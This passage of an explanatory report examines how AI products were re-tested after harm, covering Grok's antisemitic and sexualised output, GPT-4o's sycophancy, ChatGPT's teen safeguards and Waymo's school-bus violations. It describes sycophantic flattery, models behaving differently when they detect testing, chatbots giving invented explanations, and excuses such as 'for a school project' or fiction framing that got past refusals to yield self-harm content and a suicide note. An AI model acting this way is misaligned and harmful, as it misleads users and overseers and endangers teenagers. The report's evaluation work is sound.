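# Re-testing an AI system after it has harmed users: how to check that its behaviour has changed

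## What is a re-test after harm, and why is an apology not enough?

A re-test is a check on whether an AI product still behaves harmfully after it has harmed people and its maker has announced a fix. A "fix" here is any change a company makes to stop the behaviour, from retraining the system to switching part of it off. The tester puts the product back into the situation in which it failed, or as close to it as possible, and records what it does. The method applies to chatbots, image generators, driverless cars, advertising systems and software that analyses faces.

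A re-test starts from a known failure that harmed someone. An investigator can at least partly reconstruct the failure conditions: who the user was, what kind of account they had, what they had typed beforehand, and which version of the product was running. A tester who ignores these conditions may get a reassuring result about a different situation.

Companies do several things that resemble a re-test, and Elon Musk's company xAI did most of them in one episode. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok, which runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler, and in some posts called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies, looked for the cause, apologised and changed the product.

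A company may run a pre-release test on an update. Nobody knows at that stage what will go wrong, so the test has to cover many possible harms, each of them thinly. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of the US Congress asked whether the evaluations before two of that year's updates had shown any sign of trouble.

After the harm, xAI investigated the root cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's account. Its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of Grok's instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies. They blamed three passages, including one describing the chatbot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and one asking for replies "just like a human". This comes close to a re-test because it also reruns the failure,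 but it only identifies which part to change. Engineers still have to put the changed product through the same conversations to find out whether the change worked. xAI's statement included no failure rate (the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred) from before the change, which would have served as a baseline, or from after it.

A few days later, xAI described two further problems with its new model, Grok 4, and added that it was "actively monitoring" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Monitoring means watching ordinary use for signs of trouble. It catches failures that nobody thought to test for. But a month without trouble is weak evidence that a particular fix worked, because the conditions that caused the failure may not have come up again.

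### What a fix changes and what it leaves alone

Grok and ChatGPT, as the public knows them, are products, and the model is only one part of each. The model is the trained network that produces the text or images. The company adds written instructions, filters, a memory of earlier conversations, account settings and sometimes human staff who review flagged chats. Users encounter all of these together and cannot tell them apart.

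In Grok's case, the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message, mattered most. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to a weekend update that added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", which xAI deleted on the Tuesday. xAI later blamed different lines, old instructions that an update had restored by mistake. It wrote that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase highlighted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. If so, the model that produced the Hitler posts stayed in service and only its instructions changed. That may well have been the correct fix, but it also means that the model was still able to produce such posts.

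The same product can also give different answers to the same question on the same day. A language model builds its reply a word or a fragment of a word at a time, calculating how probable each continuation is, and most products then pick among the likely ones partly at random. One different word early on can change the rest of the reply. The product may also have searched the web, retrieved an earlier chat or moved to a newer version of the model without telling the user. *Chatbot apologies*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, warns readers of its own examples that even the same chatbot will give different results at different times. So when a journalist retypes the notorious prompt and gets a polite refusal, the fix may have worked, or the journalist may have got one of the good replies by chance.

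Companies have seven main ways of changing a product after harm.

| Fix | What the company does | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version of the model or its instructions | The earlier version's own faults, which nobody may have looked for |
| New instructions | Rewrites the text that the model receives before the user's | The model, and so everything it is able to produce |
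| Retraining | Adjusts the model with further examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour | Possibly, behaviour in situations unlike the examples; the rest of the product |
| Filter | Adds a program that blocks certain requests or replies | The model behind the filter; whatever the filter fails to recognise |
| Feature removed | Switches off one function, such as image editing | The model's underlying ability, which other functions may still reach |
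| Access restricted | Shuts out some users, such as minors | The behaviour towards everyone who still gets in |
| Staff procedure changed | Tells employees to act differently on what they see | What the product produces for the user |

After xAI removed the lines it blamed for Grok's original posts from the instructions, the name "MechaHitler" soon returned through web search. In the post that Willison quotes, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname to give when users asked for one, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI again responded by changing the instructions, saying it had "tweaked the prompts".

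Companies also combine fixes. Synthesia, which makes a video generator, responded to a defamatory video by limiting content creation to verified business customers and banning topics such as politics and race, according to *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025). A re-test would have to check whether unverified users can still create content and what verified customers can still make.

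### Three kinds of statement

News reports after an AI failure often fail to distinguish between an "apology" generated by the chatbot, an apology from the company, and a policy statement about what the company will do from now on. People can learn very different things from each.

In the first days of 2026, after Grok had generated a sexualised image of two young girls, a user asked it to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The note expressed regret, referred to "a failure in safeguards" and gave an assurance that xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) recounts that Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and others ran headlines to the effect that Grok had apologised and was fixing the problem. Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote one that told anyone upset by mere pixels to log off. Other users had the apology rewritten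 in the voice of a *Star Wars* character. Techdirt found no sign that anyone at xAI had admitted or changed anything. Five days later, it noted, Wired reporters counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes of Grok's public output. Restrictions came later, after what Landers, Cuevas and Craig, in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, describe as outrage around the world.

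A chatbot's apology or explanation is evidence of what the user asked for. Magnus and colleagues make this argument at greater length, and two of their examples illustrate it. A user opened a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost $130. Copilot immediately apologised warmly, though nothing in the conversation showed that the wrong answer had ever existed. In another exchange, a user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model why it would not supply links to its sources. It cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a site. When the user objected that this made no sense, it withdrew that explanation and offered another, about training data and instructions. Neither the apology nor the explanations gave the user reliable information about the system.

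The paper also draws on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of what he calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind a person can give. The tenth is a commitment to reform, which the offender demonstrates over time by "resisting opportunities and temptations to reoffend". Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot cannot make such a commitment because it has no intentions and cannot bind itself. Even if it performs better after an apology, they argue, the improvement does not reveal a decision that the apology expressed. They allow that a future chatbot might apologise only when it had in fact gone wrong, and might signal credibly that it would avoid similar errors, in which case its apologies would carry information. But somebody would still have to re-test the chatbot, comparing its later behaviour with the signal, to establish that the signal was credible.

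Users still respond to apologies. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 online participants short scenes in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. The mistake was a gender stereotype, an invented citation or a wrong booking time. Participants chose between two apologies at a time, each of which was rote ("I'm sorry"), explanatory or empathic. Overall, they preferred explanatory apologies and liked rote ones least. For the gender stereotype, they preferred empathic apologies, and some saw the explanation as an excuse.

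Two features of the experiment limit how far its result applies to a company that has harmed someone. First, the researchers wrote the apologies themselves, so people had drafted and checked the explanations, unlike the ones the Llama chatbot came up with. Second, every apology led to the same successful correction, to isolate the effect of the wording. The experiment therefore measures which apologies people prefer when the correction succeeds. A small share of those who chose the explanatory apology said it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy or able to correct itself, but a company could earn that trust with better phrasing alone.

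A company's apology is different, because the people who issue it can mean it and can answer for it. In April 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia after a shooting there. His letter, quoted in The American Bazaar, acknowledged that OpenAI had banned an account the previous June and "did not alert law enforcement". The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families", as The Next Web (2026) reported. An apology like this is good evidence about the past, because it shows that the company accepts a version of events. It also identifies a lapse that a tester can start from. But it doesn't show how the product or the staff behave now.

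OpenAI made its promises separately, in a letter to Canadian ministers. The company had brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help judge difficult cases, and had loosened its criteria so that staff can refer a case to police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI wrote that under the new procedure it would refer the account from June 2025 if it discovered it today. This is a prediction by the people who wrote the procedure and already knew how the case ended, although it is unusually specific for a policy statement and resembles a re-test result in applying a new procedure to the same case and reporting a different outcome. To test it, OpenAI could mix the account's record in with many others, give them to reviewers who do not recognise it, and count how often they refer it and how many harmless users they also refer.

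Policy statements sometimes fail, which is the reason to test them. In May 2025, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial after an update. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to stop anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. Less than two months later, another update gave the model the wrong instructions, and members of Congress asked in their letter what had become of those checks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI called the July failure an isolated incident, which is hard to accept after what happened in May.

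### How often anything follows the words

Xiao and colleagues provide the best available evidence on what usually happens after harm. They took 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and sorted the responses into ten kinds of action under four headings. Acknowledgement, which covers public outcry and statements by the party responsible, occurred in 54% of incidents. Attribution, which covers investigations and lawsuits, occurred in 47%. Only 15% led to a remedy, meaning penalties or compensation, and 28% led to reform, which covers redesigns, takedowns, shutdowns and changes of law or policy.

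Because one incident can fall under several headings, the figures give only limits on the share that went beyond acknowledgement. At least 47% of incidents did, if an investigation or a lawsuit counts. Between 28% and 43% were followed by remedy, reform or both.

The finer categories matter more for re-testing. The party responsible made a public statement in 541 incidents, or 51%. Somebody redesigned the system in 112, took down content or recalled a product in 121, and discontinued a product or feature in 47. These add up to at most 280 incidents, about 26%, in which anyone visibly changed or withdrew what had caused the harm. The true figure could be higher, since the repository relies mainly on press coverage and companies can change a product without announcing it. The counts are also somewhat imprecise because a language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed with human coders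 on the type of action 87% of the time.

None of the ten kinds of action is a check on whether a fix worked. The list includes investigations, but these are inquiries into the incident. Checks on fixes may be too rare to form a category, or the press may seldom report them.

### Maimonides on complete repentance

People wanted more than words from wrongdoers long before software existed. Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist, defines complete repentance at the start of the second chapter of his laws of repentance. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, a person has completely repented when he meets the same situation in which he sinned, could commit the sin again, and abstains because of his repentance, "not because of fear or a lack of strength". A plainer version, Sefaria's *Repentance in A Few Not-So-Easy Steps*, uses "inability"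 instead of "a lack of strength". Maimonides' example is a man who had forbidden relations with a woman and is later alone with her in the same country, his desire and bodily strength undiminished, but holds back.

He requires confession, and it must name the particular sin. But he compares someone who confesses without resolving to stop to a person who enters a ritual bath still holding the dead lizard that makes him unclean. An offender who does stop must still repay and appease the victim. Likewise, a company does not compensate anyone by passing a re-test, and Xiao and colleagues found compensation in only 65 of their 1,060 incidents.

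Maimonides was writing about people, and the comparison with AI systems is this report's own. The comparison is limited because software has no remorse for a tester to detect. But his definition still offers a standard of evidence for AI systems, which is that good behaviour shows something has changed only if the old behaviour was still possible and nothing else explains its absence. This standard leads to three questions to ask about any fix.

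The conditions of a re-test are comparable to the original if they match it in every respect that anyone has reason to think contributed to the harm. Maimonides specifies the country, the privacy and the desire because each had a part in the original act. For a chatbot, the equivalents might be a conversation of several hours, an account registered to a child, or a memory function that was switched on. A single question typed into a new adult account reproduces none of these.

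A re-test can show that a system's behaviour has changed only if the system could still have done the harm during the test. On the evening of 8 July 2025, Grok posted no antisemitic replies because xAI had paused all its replies. A tester that night would have recorded a perfect score, but it would have reflected only the pause. It is easy to make the same mistake in less obvious ways, for instance when the test account lacks the feature that caused the harm, or when a filter stops the request before the model receives it, so that the test measures the filter instead.

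The system may have refrained only because it was being watched, which is the nearest counterpart to fear in Maimonides' account of repentance. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do, and a company's staff may closely monitor the prompt that reporters are retyping.

There is a serious case that Maimonides' standard suits people better than products. He ranks restraint above incapacity because it reveals something about the person, and a chatbot, if Magnus and colleagues are right, has no character to reveal. The people a product might harm next want the harm not to happen. An engineer protects them better by making it impossible than by making it unlikely, because a system that could still cause it carries a risk that no finite number of tests brings to zero. Maimonides offers some support for this, since he counts a man who repents when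 he is too old to sin as a penitent, though of a lower rank, and advises every penitent to keep far away from the object of his sin. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay for good after several attempts to repair it had failed to stop the offensive output. Another round of repair and testing seems unlikely to have added anything.

The argument seems right when the dangerous function is separate from the system's other functions and few people need it. It is weaker when the same ability can both help and harm. A chatbot that cannot discuss suicide at all cannot give a desperate user lethal advice, but would also be unable to persuade that user to call for help.

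A company that removes the ability still owes a re-test. One success is enough to disprove the claim that the product *cannot* do the thing, whereas checking that it does the thing less often takes many runs and a comparison of rates. The tester therefore tries the phone app as well as the website, older versions, other languages, accounts in other countries, and other products built on the same model. Xiao and colleagues point out that companies have no obligation to explain a withdrawal or to keep to it, and that similar functions sometimes reappear in modified form, so the tester has to try again after the next few updates.

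## What did testers find when they went back to chatbots after a promised fix?

Since the spring of 2025, reporters and nonprofit groups have tested ChatGPT and Grok after their developers announced fixes, and mostly found that the harmful behaviour still occurred. It is harder to say whether it occurred less often, because only one group, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had tested the same product with the same prompts before the fix.

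### GPT-4o's flattery, spring 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful and delusional statements. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

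Before release, OpenAI staff tested the update on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, personality and other subjects. They also ran safety tests, mostly on what a malicious user might get the model to do. Experienced employees chatted with it, which the company calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The results on the question sets looked good, and the users liked the new version. Some of the employees felt that the model was slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The company released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

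The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on those buttons, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it, and the old version might even have looked worse.

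Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it was testing further fixes and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it also promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and take its hand testers more seriously.

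OpenAI withdrew the update, but it is unclear how sycophantic the restored version was. OpenAI described that version's responses as "more balanced", but its account includes no sycophancy rate for either version. The company had no test for sycophancy before the rollback, though it could have measured a baseline afterwards by giving both versions the same conversations. If staff were already discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before April, the rollback would have removed only what the update had added.

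In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked whether ChatGPT had been fixed and what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them before the launch. The second question matters for OpenAI's promise because a new sycophancy test is useful only if the April update would have failed it. OpenAI could find out by running the test on the version it withdrew. If that version passes, a pass by any later version means very little.

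OpenAI has re-tested known failures on a newer model at least once since then. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that four chatbots had given its investigators information that could help someone plan an attack. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI ran its own comparison, giving its newer GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives.

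### Grok's sexualised images, early 2026

X responded to the flood of sexualised images in January 2026 by announcing new curbs on Grok's public output. Nine Reuters reporters then gave the chatbot a series of prompts to test whether, and in what circumstances, it would still make such images of people who had not agreed to them. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, found that Grok still did so, even when users explicitly warned that the subjects did not consent.

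Once a user has warned Grok that the woman in a photo objects, any sexualised image of her counts as a failure. Without that warning, a company could say that a user who asked to see a woman with fewer clothes on may have been editing her own picture, or a willing friend's. Using nine reporters also makes it less likely that the finding came from one odd account or one lucky phrasing, although nine reporters trying to provoke a failure are not a sample of Grok's ordinary users.

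The curbs that X announced covered only what Grok shows in public, not everything it will make. Fewer public images would help the people in them, because part of the harm comes from others seeing the images. But someone can still make an image privately and send it to the victim's classmates or colleagues. A tester who only repeated Wired's count of Grok's public images after the curbs could have recorded a steep fall even if the chatbot was answering every private request as before.

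For the same reason, Wired's count cannot serve as a baseline for the Reuters test, in which reporters wrote their own prompts and checked the results. They also started after X had announced the curbs. According to Reuters' headline, Grok produced the images "at times", so it evidently refused some requests, and the curbs may have caused some of those refusals. To find out, someone would have had to try the same prompts in December.

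The lack of a baseline may not matter much in this case. Every image of this kind harms an identifiable person, so a company can't take much comfort from making fewer of them, and Reuters could show without a baseline that the curbs had not stopped Grok from making them.

### ChatGPT for Teens, summer and autumn 2026

In September 2025 OpenAI gave parents some control over their children's ChatGPT accounts. Two months later Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, still rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" as a source of mental health support. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The company promised stronger protections, wider parental alerts, a study mode that parents could schedule,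 and a chatbot that behaved less like a friend.

Common Sense Media's testing arm had just finished a full round of tests on ChatGPT's teen accounts when the announcement came, and it decided to repeat them. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September, with about 2,000 prompts in each. For the second round, the testers checked that their accounts had received the new mode, then used the same prompts and test plan on the same kinds of accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the results.

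The most informative part concerns 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that a good answer to 201 of them would refer the teenager to a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or other medical help. Because they decided this in advance, nobody could adjust the standard after seeing the answers. Posing as 13-year-olds with a linked parent account, the testers then sent the prompts and recorded what each answer contained.

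| Content of the answers to the 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

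After the launch, ChatGPT pointed teenagers to hotlines and professionals less often and to their parents or other adults more often. About six fewer answers out of 201 included any resource, a drop that might be due to chance. About 20 fewer answers included a hotline.

Some topics changed much more than the average, in both directions. On depression, 63% of answers named a hotline before the launch and 3% did afterwards. The share fell from 44% to zero for prompts about mood, from 25% to zero for mania, and from 64% to 32% for psychosis. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, while the share with any resource stayed at 88%. On substance use, the share naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. No eating disorder answers named a hotline in either round, though the share with some kind of resource rose from 78% to 83%. Some of these topics had few prompts, so a few answers can change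 their percentages a lot. But a company that looked only at the overall hotline rate would see a ten-point fall and miss that hotlines had nearly disappeared from answers about depression and become much more common in answers about substance use.

Part of the change is defensible, because a 13-year-old who feels low may do better to talk to her mother than to ring a stranger, and ChatGPT now recommends that more consistently. The institute's clinical reviewers also found much of what the chatbot said after the launch clinically sound, and in some areas better than before. It refused to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories, would not help her hide her behaviour from her mother, and treated her near-fainting and fluttering heartbeat as signs of danger. But the psychiatrists had identified the 201 prompts as ones that needed a crisis resource. A trusted adult is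 also a poor substitute for such a resource when the danger is at home, as it was for one of the institute's test characters, a 14-year-old living with an abusive father.

The answers had also become about half as long, which may explain several of the losses, since a short answer has less room for a phone number or a question. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often about whether the teenager was dizzy or had taken something, but afterwards 13% did. The institute welcomed the shorter messages but found them harder to read, with matched prompts showing a rise from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level.

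The testers also checked whether ChatGPT offered crisis resources when none were needed. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD, a common attention disorder, called for a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT supplied one in 27 cases. One needless referral does little harm, but the institute worries that teenagers who keep getting them will have stopped reading them by the time one matters. A company could also score 100% on the crisis prompts by attaching a hotline to every answer, and only testing with harmless prompts would reveal this. ChatGPT supplied a resource in three in four of the cases that called for one, a lower rate than for the ADHD prompts, which suggests that referrals depended on something other than the seriousness of the situation.

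Testers found little sign of some of the promised changes. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 bar the model from suggesting that it has personal feelings for them, and the announcement said that ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence. The testers sent 168 prompts on such subjects from a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, before and after the launch. Most of the answers were functionally identical, and several were nearly the same word for word. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, it told her in both rounds, "You don't have to stop talking to me." As in July, it also continued violent role-play after saying that it wouldn't. It refused sexual and romantic role-play in both rounds, which is good, but it already did so before the launch, so those refusals aren't evidence that the launch changed its behaviour.

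Homework is the clearest case of a safeguard that appeared but had no effect. OpenAI had promised reminders that would recognise when a teenager was trying to get out of an assignment and steer them towards study mode. With study mode off, a reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT did the homework in all 80 runs, up from about 80% before the launch. If the testers had recorded only whether the reminder appeared, they would have counted it as a success.

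#### The missing parental alerts

OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's if its systems detect a high-risk conversation. The institute tested what triggers an alert. Its testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history, linked each to a parent's account, and played four teenagers in crisis: one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and although they were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges, no parent account received an alert.

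Testers received only four alerts during the main rounds of testing. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which the psychiatrists had marked as warranting a crisis resource. It produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, an account that sent 450 prompts, 251 of them marked that way, also produced two, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The later alerts were faster and met OpenAI's one-hour target. The institute compared the old accounts with fresh ones and concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

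OpenAI offered another explanation when it reviewed a draft of the assessment. It told the institute that alerts can arrive only after a parent's and a child's account have been linked for about three hours, and it has since added this to a help page. In a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI also said that most of the testing might have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute checked its records and found that some of the fresh accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It said that it stood by its interpretation.

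OpenAI's objection is valid for part of the alert test. Accounts linked for less than three hours could not have produced an alert, so the lack of alerts from them shows only that a new link does not work yet. Testing Grok while xAI had paused its replies was the same mistake. The accounts linked for longer are better evidence, but the institute does not say how many there were, and they don't prove its theory about account history. The accounts that produced alerts had a long history, but they had also been linked for much longer and were on a paid plan, while all the fresh accounts were free. Eating disorder alerts also went live only on 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them. A tester could separate these explanations by linking some accounts, leaving them unused for a week and then starting a crisis conversation.

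The objection applies only to the parental alerts. It does not affect the findings on whether ChatGPT names a hotline, or on the teen mode, which switches on by age without a linked account. Even for alerts, the explanation confirms a gap in protection. A mother who linked her account at six because she was frightened about that evening would get no alerts until about nine, and OpenAI's help page did not mention the delay until the institute asked.

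The institute lists its own limitations. It did not test voice conversations, image generation or group chats, and all its accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with each other, which matters little for spotting a hotline number but more for judging whether a chatbot is talking like a friend. The most serious limitation is that it ran the rounds one after the other. If OpenAI also changed the underlying model between July and late September, the before-and-after figures mix the effects of that change and the teen mode. The cause makes no difference to a parent, whose child met a chatbot that named fewer hotlines in September, but it matters a great deal to an engineer, because undoing the teen mode would not bring the hotlines back if a new model had removed them.

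### *Fake Friend* and *Safety Not Found*, 2025 and 2026

The most widely quoted numbers on ChatGPT and teenagers come from two reports that a different nonprofit published fifteen months apart. Subtracting one report's numbers from the other's may be misleading.

The first test is described in *Fake Friend* (August 2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for regulation of online platforms. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on her weight and a boy curious about drink and drugs. They worked through 20 prepared prompts with each, for up to two hours, and took up the chatbot's own suggestions. If ChatGPT refused, they said that the request was for a friend or a presentation. Of the 60 prompts, 45 led to a harmful answer, and one conversation ended with a set of suicide notes. The Associated Press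 reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the chatbot typically gave a warning and then went on to detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI replied that it was still working to refine the chatbot.

The famous figure of 53% harmful answers comes from a second test in the same report. Because ChatGPT does not always give the same answer, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use a model directly. They labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Of the 1,200 answers, 638 were harmful. The rate was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders.

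ChatGPT's harmful answers, 53% of the total, all came from 36 of the 60 prompts. Those 36 prompts produced 720 answers, about 89% of them harmful. The other 24 prompts produced nothing harmful in 20 attempts each. The 53% therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. Their list included direct requests for ways to self-harm, but also questions about which foods relieve stress and whether steroids make people taller. Replacing ten of the milder questions with blunter ones could change the percentage a good deal without any change in ChatGPT.

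In October 2025 the centre sent 120 prompts each to GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. OpenAI had claimed that its latest models were safer, but the researchers found GPT-5 more likely to give harmful answers, Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The researchers pointed to OpenAI's replacement of outright refusals with "safe completions", in which the model is meant to give as much of an answer as it safely can, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). Testing both models in one study is more reliable for detecting a change than comparing reports from different years, but this study did not cover the protections that OpenAI later built around the models.

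The centre returned to those protections in *Safety Not Found*, published in November 2026. The researchers used four accounts with a 13-year-old's date of birth, in Ireland, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account in the same country. Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un "adolescente"* reports that about 41% of their queries on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse received harmful answers. The share rose to 82% when the researchers included attempts to get round the safeguards, such as saying the request was for homework. When told it was for a fiction exercise, ChatGPT wrote a farewell note to a child's parents in 57 seconds. The linked parents did not reliably receive alerts, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*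 (2026), they received none in almost all cases.

The safeguards had some effect. The researchers noted that answers often came with warnings or emergency information, and that follow-up questions usually led to a flat refusal or a longer, harmless answer. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained dangerous material, even alongside a warning. OpenAI said that it was studying the results, but that it was difficult to draw general conclusions from a method that did not reflect ordinary use and that the researchers had not applied consistently across AI products. The complaint about ordinary use is fair as a warning against reading the 41% as the share of teenagers' conversations that go wrong. But it is a weak defence of the safeguard, because claiming that something is for school is one of the first things a 13-year-old would think of.

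#### Did the rate fall from 53% to 41%?

The drop in harmful answers from 53% to 41% does not show that OpenAI's changes worked, because the two tests were run under different conditions. The first sent prompts to GPT-4o through the API, with no account, stated age or parent involved, while the second used teenage accounts in the finished product with every protection in place. The definition of harm also seems to have widened, since the later report counted answers that presented dangerous behaviour as positive or normal. Even with identical prompts, nobody could say how much of the 12-point difference came from OpenAI's work.

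Because of these two differences, the true fall may have been more than 12 points. In 2025 the API gave harmful answers to 36 out of 60 prompts and ChatGPT itself to 45, so a test of the finished product at that time might have come out above 53%. A wider definition of harm would also push the later figure up.

A closer comparison suggests that the protections achieved nothing against a child who persists. In 2025, testers used ChatGPT on the accounts of supposed 13-year-olds and made excuses when it refused, and 75% of the prompts led to harm. The nearest equivalent from 2026 is the 82%, which also comes from 13-year-olds' accounts and includes excuses. This comparison is rough too, because the 2025 testers talked for up to two hours and followed the chatbot's suggestions. But since one pair of figures suggests a fall and a more similar pair suggests none, neither pair is strong evidence.

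The centre can show, without comparing percentages, that a known weakness survived. *Fake Friend* told OpenAI in August 2025 that the words "for a presentation" or "I'm doing a school project on it" were enough to get past a refusal. In November 2026, after the launch of a version made for teenagers, a homework excuse still worked. The rise from 41% to 82% is a sounder comparison than the fall from 53% to 41%, because the 41% and 82% figures come from the same accounts and researchers and use the same definition of harm.

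The centre's results appear to conflict with those of the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested the same teen mode in the same autumn. The institute found that ChatGPT did not generally supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and faulted it mainly for failing to direct teenagers to help. The centre reported that ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm and drugs to induce vomiting. OpenAI might have changed the product between the tests, or the centre might have used a stricter definition of harm. The style of the prompts may also explain the difference. Many of the institute's prompts came from a teenager describing her own distress, with cuts, fainting and sleepless nights, while those the centre published in 2025 mostly asked in a detached way about what "people" or "someone" might do. A chatbot could easily handle the first kind well and the second badly. If so, a child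 who hides her distress gets less protection than one who admits to it. The two groups could check this by running each other's prompts.

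## What happened when fixes to driverless cars, advertising and face-analysis systems were checked?

Most people who tested chatbots after a fix had no measurement from before it. Outsiders who checked other kinds of AI product have sometimes been able to compare the product with and without the fix. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, filmed driverless cars in the same way before and after a software update. Researchers studying Meta's advertising system found a way to switch the fix on and off. Auditors of face-analysis software ran the same photographs through it in 2017 and 2018.

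### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In Texas, as in other states, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

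Austin's school buses filmed 19 violations by Waymo cars from the first day of school, 19 August, to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

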